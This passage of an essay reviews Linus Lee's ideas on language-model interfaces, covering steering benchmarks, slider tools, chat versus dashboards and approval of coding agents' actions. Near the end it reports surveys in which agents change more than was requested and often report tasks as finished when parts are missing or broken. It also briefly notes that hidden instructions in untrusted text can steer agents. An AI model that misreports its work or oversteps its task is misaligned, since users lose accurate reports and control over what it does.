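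His own evidence for that is thin. When he added history, baking and seafaring to the embedding of the description of his research, the resulting sentence mentioned shipwrecks, cake decorations and "the craft of sailing and vanilla", but kept almost nothing of the original. He also didn't compare this with giving a language model the same three instructions in words.

### Reading and steering

Lee was in effect making two claims, that people can read a model's features and that features make better controls than words. *AxBench*, a January 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested both on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts for each test. Lee rebuilt text from an edited embedding, while *AxBench* steered the models by changing their internal numbers as they wrote. But it found its directions by methods very close to his.

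For reading, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer full of the concept still scores 0 if it is irrelevant to the request.

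| Method | Reading (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Subtracting averages, much as Lee did in 2023, was the best method for reading a concept, and it beat the sparse autoencoder at both reading and steering. The linear probe, a simple classifier that learns which direction best separates the two groups, was almost as good at reading but the worst of the five methods at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the sparse autoencoder's feature made up most of its shortfall in reading but did not improve its steering.

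The claim about reading therefore holds up well, at least for concepts that somebody has already named and illustrated. Lee himself later moved toward tools for reading. His July 2024 talk, *A notebook for seeing with language models*, presents an early design for a notebook that finds documents sharing a concept with the user's notes and charts how common the concept is over time. The notebook doesn't rewrite any text, so a slightly wrong feature does less harm. *Latent manipulator* (Raval, Dunnell and Lippman, 2026) applies a similar idea to maps of document collections. A user defines a concept with contrasting examples, then strengthens or weakens it to rearrange the map. In case studies, this brought out shared methods in research papers from different areas, but the studies don't measure whether readers learn more.

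The claim about control has held up less well, though the gap has narrowed. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that affect the output. Only the second kind steers well, and a feature can look relevant to a concept without belonging to it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed poor steering to the features' labels. When they relabelled features using the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, the sparse autoencoder steered about as well as LoRA, a form of extra training that needs little compute. They call steering "controlled damage". It still did worse than prompting, which they note has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

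Newer steering methods have since beaten prompting in some of these comparisons. The method in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which is trained to imitate the changes a prompt makes inside the model, beat prompting on two parts of AxBench, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting still did better on AxBench, but a new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models tested.

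That split makes sense because a model told to write about a topic such as baseball will do so, but it is harder to say in words exactly how cheerful a paragraph should be. One of Lee's sliders controlled cheerfulness.

Another approach is to build the controls into the model from the start. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has to pass its predictions through a layer of named concepts. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts and reported that steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84% of the text quality. The test didn't include prompting, so it can't show whether steering or prompting works better.

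### Sliders in use

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether writers are better off with a slider, which none of these benchmarks measures. One of the experiments used sliders made from words.

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users turn a word in a prompt, such as "funny", into a slider. For each token, the system compares its probability with and without "funny" in the prompt, then increases or reduces the difference. If "funny" doubles a token's probability from 2% to 4%, a slider set to 3 doubles it three times, from 2% to 16%, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The sliders gave finer control than writing "formality: 2/7" in the prompt. A one-step increase in the setting raised the perceived strength by 0.61 steps on average, compared with 0.32 for the written number.

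Twelve people then used the system to reproduce target texts. They met 3.61 of four requirements on average, compared with 3.31 with prompting alone. Sliders accounted for 84% of their adjustments in that task, and switches, menus and number controls made up the rest. This supports Lee's interest in continuous control, although people naturally adjust a slider more than a switch. The system also shows that a slider can control text without editing its embedding.

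The system most similar to Lee's prototype, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026), steers the model itself. It has a small model answer the same prompt thirty times, finds up to three directions in which that model's internal numbers vary most, and has another model name them. Each direction becomes a slider, with a label such as "Urgency" or "Formality". Sixteen people revised texts with these sliders and with ordinary prompts. With sliders, the median effort rating fell from 6 out of 7 to 2, and the average time per task fell from 5.7 minutes to 3.2, even though each slider change took about fifteen seconds to produce new text. People felt equally successful with both methods.

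Participants were lukewarm about the sliders' precision, giving a median rating of 4.5 out of 7 to the statement that sliders changed only what their labels described. Eleven of the sixteen preferred the sliders overall, which is too few to rule out chance. The experiment had told participants to rely on the sliders alone, but they wanted prompts as well.

All sixteen said the sliders offered changes they wanted, and fifteen said they wouldn't have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One person wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't find the word, and recognised it in a slider called "Dissonance". So reading a model's features may help most by suggesting what to change, even if a prompt can make the change just as well. The experiment doesn't settle this, because nobody tried sliders that a language model had simply made up.

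## Guiding users and supervising agents

Some users of Notion AI had the same problem as the writer who recognised the change they wanted in a slider called "Dissonance". Friends of Lee's tried the product, thought it was cool and then couldn't see where it fitted into their own work. An empty prompt box accepts anything, so it gives no hint of what is worth asking. swyx said on the podcast that he tended to blame himself for not being creative enough to think of uses, and Lee replied that this wasn't necessarily swyx's fault.

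### Three levels of use

A box that takes text and returns text also suggests that the tool is for writing. Lee ranked writing lowest, below finding and combining knowledge, with automation at the top. Suppose a company has notes from forty sales calls. At the first level, a model drafts a follow-up email. At the second, it searches the notes for the reasons customers gave for leaving and combines them into one answer. At the third, it opens a task for the engineers whenever a new call mentions a known fault. The email is the easiest to build, but Lee placed the value of knowledge work in "all the thinking that goes on before you write those words".

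Lee distinguishes the levels by what the person wants to end up with. They overlap, since a model often automates a task by writing code, which is also text.

Software development is a hard test for Lee's claim that most knowledge work isn't text generation, because a programmer's product is text. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. When asked where most of their prompting effort went, 45% chose writing or modifying code, but almost as many chose research and learning (43%) or debugging (42%). Developers have also adopted agents quickly. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by the programming site Stack Overflow, in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

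### One box, two interfaces

Lee pictured the tasks people might give a language model as a space, with clusters it handles well and other areas it handles badly. Designers make a product easier to use by narrowing the choices to guide people towards those clusters. But people value language models because they can ask for anything, so every restriction removes some of what makes the model useful.

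His example was a system that answers questions from a company's documents. If the input box looks like a messaging app, people type "hi", make small talk and ask odd questions. If the same box sits beside a search button, they type keywords or a proper question. The model is identical, but people know what to expect from a search bar, and the engineers can tune the system for a narrower range of inputs. But with a search bar, someone who has just found a list of contracts is less likely to follow up with "which of these can we still cancel?", even if the model could answer.

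Notion compromised by suggesting prompts that the team had written and tested for common jobs, such as summaries and blog drafts, and keeping a free prompt as an "escape hatch". Expert users could write whatever they liked there, and Notion could learn from them, because its most enthusiastic users kept inventing uses that the team hadn't thought of.

### The arguments about chat

In a 2022 essay, Lee made the more specific complaint that chat is a poor place to keep track of information. Someone booking a trip on the travel site Expedia can see the outbound flight while choosing the return. In a conversation, the outbound flight scrolls away, and the traveller has to remember it or ask again. People have the same difficulty when they manage a project, compare options or follow instructions through chat. Lee thought conversation worked well for checking the weather or sending a message, where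 there is nothing to keep in mind afterwards. For longer tasks, he wanted the person and the model to work on a shared document, where the important facts would stay on the page.

The case for chat is also strong, because anyone who can send a text message already knows how to use it, including people who get lost in menus. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) cite a randomised trial in which a conversational tool helped people with low literacy find health information that they couldn't find with an ordinary search engine.

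Chat also handles tasks that no designer foresaw. Fanelli pointed out that ChatGPT spread because people used it for things they hadn't thought a computer could do, such as writing poems and solving riddles. Users wouldn't have discovered those abilities in a product that only had buttons for a few sensible tasks.

A chat box also improves whenever the model does, whereas a screen with buttons for the six things a 2023 model did well has to be redesigned to offer what a later model can do. Lee's approach depends on knowing where the clumps are, and they have moved fast. His own alternatives weren't ready to replace chat either. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Interfacing with AI, with Linus Lee of Notion*, he said that most of his research prototypes weren't good enough to be useful.

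### What the comparisons found

An experiment with factory data comes close to testing Lee's complaint. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. Each person did three tasks, the easiest of which was to find the day with the lowest consumption. The other two required combining more pieces of information.

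| Task | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chatbot (0–1) | Accuracy with dashboard (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 s | 118 s | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Medium | 209 s | 181 s | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Hard | 380 s | 339 s | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the easy task, while the dashboard's lead on the other two could be chance. People found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but that gap more than halved between the easy task and the hard one. These results roughly fit Lee's argument, since charts stay on the screen while people compare them. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, and practice probably helps more with an unfamiliar dashboard than with a chat box. In a smaller exploratory study, *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), eight participants felt more confident with the chatbot,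 eight with the dashboard and four with both.

A fixed dashboard only suits questions its designers expected. A model can instead build a new interface for each request, such as a practice tool for someone who wants to learn the piano. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 428 people compare such interfaces with chat answers to 100 requests. The generated interfaces beat text answers from Claude 3.7 by 84% to 12%, and answers from GPT-4o by 69% to 30%. The interfaces did best on data analysis and won only half the comparisons on advanced AI topics, where a plain explanation often worked as well. One participant said that most people already know how to use a chatbot, while the generated app was complex and unfamiliar.

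Google researchers Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Generative UI*. Raters preferred generated web pages to ordinary chat answers in 82.8% of comparisons, though they saw finished pages, and a real user might wait a minute or two for one. When the generated pages were compared with pages that human developers had built for the same prompts, raters preferred the developers' pages 50% of the time and the generated ones 35%. The share of generated pages with errors fell from 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Generated interfaces therefore share two of chat's advantages, because they start from a typed request and get better with each new model.

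Both studies measured which result people liked, not whether it helped them get a job done. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes a system for jobs such as booking a flight. An agent looks up the records, then generates a form that shows the available flights and asks only for the missing details. In a survey of reviewers, the forms reduced the average number of exchanges from 3.4 to 1.2. That may not save much time, since filling in one form can take as long as answering three short questions.

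Dizon and colleagues timed 73 students on sixteen tasks in a web application, such as editing posts and deleting users. One group had only the normal screens, another could also use a chat assistant, and the third was told to use the assistant as much as possible. The third group averaged 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10.0 for the group without an assistant. But they took 46.6 seconds per task compared with 48.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

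These studies suggest that chat is good for reaching one piece of information quickly, but that a display that stays on screen helps more when people need to compare several things. Notion's mix of chat-like prompts and ordinary pages seems sensible, although none of the studies tested it.

### The three-year hope

Fanelli thought the enthusiasm for prompting was a honeymoon phase. In three years, he said, "ideally, I'm not prompting anything", because products would have the right path built in.

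Those three years ended in June 2026, and people were still prompting. Leviathan and colleagues describe chat as the prevalent interface to language models, and *When Interfaces Speak*, published that October, describes most interaction between people and agents as text-based. Prompting still takes effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38% of developers said they did not use an agent when guiding and correcting it would be more work than doing the task themselves.

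Fanelli was partly right about repeated tasks. Autofill and Notion's later background agents run without a new prompt each time, though someone has to write their instructions first. For a new task, often only the user knows the details, so no product can have them built in, but a generated form can let the user choose some of them instead of typing them. Lee did not share Fanelli's hope. He saw value in "always" keeping the most general input available, and that view has held up better.

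### Trust and control

Misunderstandings matter more when an agent acts on them. Fanelli had asked an agent to prepare background notes on a podcast guest but couldn't get the format he wanted, even with examples. Lee said this was a problem of control as much as trust, because Fanelli had no easy way to convey what was in his head. If people could communicate with agents and constrain them more easily, Lee argued, "there's no need for trust anymore", because guardrails would make the agent do the right thing.

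If software fills in Fanelli's notes one field at a time in a template with fixed headings, the notes will always have the right format, but the guest may never have worked at the company listed under "Career".

Lee's zones of influence are a form of control that Notion had already built. When an AI writes only in an autofill column or an AI block, everyone can see which text it wrote and can reasonably assume that a person wrote the rest. Lee took the idea from human collaboration, where people want to know whether a colleague can open a document and who last changed it. He thought they would want to know the same about an AI.

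A zone of influence limits where an AI can write, but not what it can read. An agent that can read the payroll page and write in one public column can put someone's salary in that column. Wu and colleagues also note that instructions hidden in untrusted text can steer an agent that reads it. If an agent can send emails or run commands on a computer, restricting its writing to one column doesn't contain the effects of those actions.

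### Approval requests and batches

Swyx suggested that agents ask before doing anything destructive. Lee objected that someone with a hundred agents would spend the whole day answering notifications. If each agent asked three times an hour and each answer took twenty seconds, the person would spend 100 minutes answering for every hour the agents worked.

As an alternative, swyx proposed letting the agent act but giving the user some time to reverse the action. Lee proposed batching changes, having another AI summarise them and approving them together. Both would reduce interruptions and suit edits to a document. But nobody can reverse an email that the recipient has read. A user could also miss one bad change in a batch of fifty good ones, and the summary may leave it out. Wu and colleagues recommend that agents take low-risk actions freely, ask before risky ones and never take certain others.

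Asking for approval only helps if people read the request. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as letting the agent use the internet or read sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61% did the same. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who reported none.

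*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes this kind of inattention to "approval fatigue" and argues that designers have built agents' requests around the agent's process instead of the user's needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in that file run. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

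A quick approval isn't always careless, since some of the actions may have been familiar and safe. In the survey, which relies on developers' own accounts, 57% also say they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Wu and colleagues cite data from Anthropic showing that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, more often approve actions automatically but also more often interrupt the agent.

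Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without a close look. This may be only because they are more careful people, but the result suggests that Lee's batches should show the changes along with the summary.

### Asking for a program instead of an answer

When the hosts asked for the most interesting unsolved question in AI, Lee named predictability. A model asked for the same list twice may bullet the items with dots one time and dashes the next. This inconsistency is only a little jarring in a list but a serious problem in software that makes decisions. One remedy he liked was to have the model write a program that does the job, like the search pattern for dates he had also suggested as a way to save money.

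Suppose a document reads: "Signed 2023-05-28. Work starts on 1 June 2023, and the first invoice is due two weeks later. Part number 4471-20-38." The model might write this search pattern, which looks for four digits, two digits and two digits, separated by hyphens:

`\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}`

A test on the document gives mixed results:

- The pattern finds 2023-05-28, which is correct.
- It also finds the part number. Restricting the middle pair to 01–12 fixes this, because there is no month 20.
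- It misses "1 June 2023". A second pattern, for a number followed by a month's name and a year, would catch it.
- It misses "two weeks later", which means 15 June. No simple pattern can work that out.

A language model might well find all three dates if asked directly, but it could give a different answer next time, and the user would have to reread the document to check. The program makes the same mistakes on every run, so a single correction fixes them for all later documents. Lee called such a program a "boundary object", something a person and a computer can both work on. He also wanted to keep using programmers' methods for checking code automatically, and said it would be a shame if asking GPT-4 replaced them all.

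Someone still has to think to test the missing format, because a program that returns one date and no error looks as if it worked. Most people can't read a search pattern, but they can check its results on a few examples.

Longer programs are harder to check. Half of the developers in the survey agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. Lee's approach works best for a short program with a narrow purpose.

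### Where control is not enough

Developers' reasons for stepping in suggest that control can only partly replace trust. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changing more than requested (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. Permissions and zones of influence can stop risky commands and some of the excess changes, but they can't stop an agent from doing the wrong job within its limits.

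Lee's idea of control also included making it easier for users to tell the agent what they want, which could prevent some misunderstandings. In the survey, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The generated booking forms similarly collect missing details before the agent acts.

The interface may also need safeguards for users who aren't cautious. In an experiment by Dizon and colleagues, students used the assistant to delete records at least as readily as to update them, though they were working in a test application and had little to lose.

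When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, 59% of the answers mentioned limits on the agent, a view of what it was doing or a way to undo its actions, and 66% mentioned reliability. Developers want control, but they don't treat it as a substitute for reliability. A way to undo mistakes only helps developers who notice them, and 41% of respondents in the same survey said agents often reported a task as finished when parts were missing or broken.
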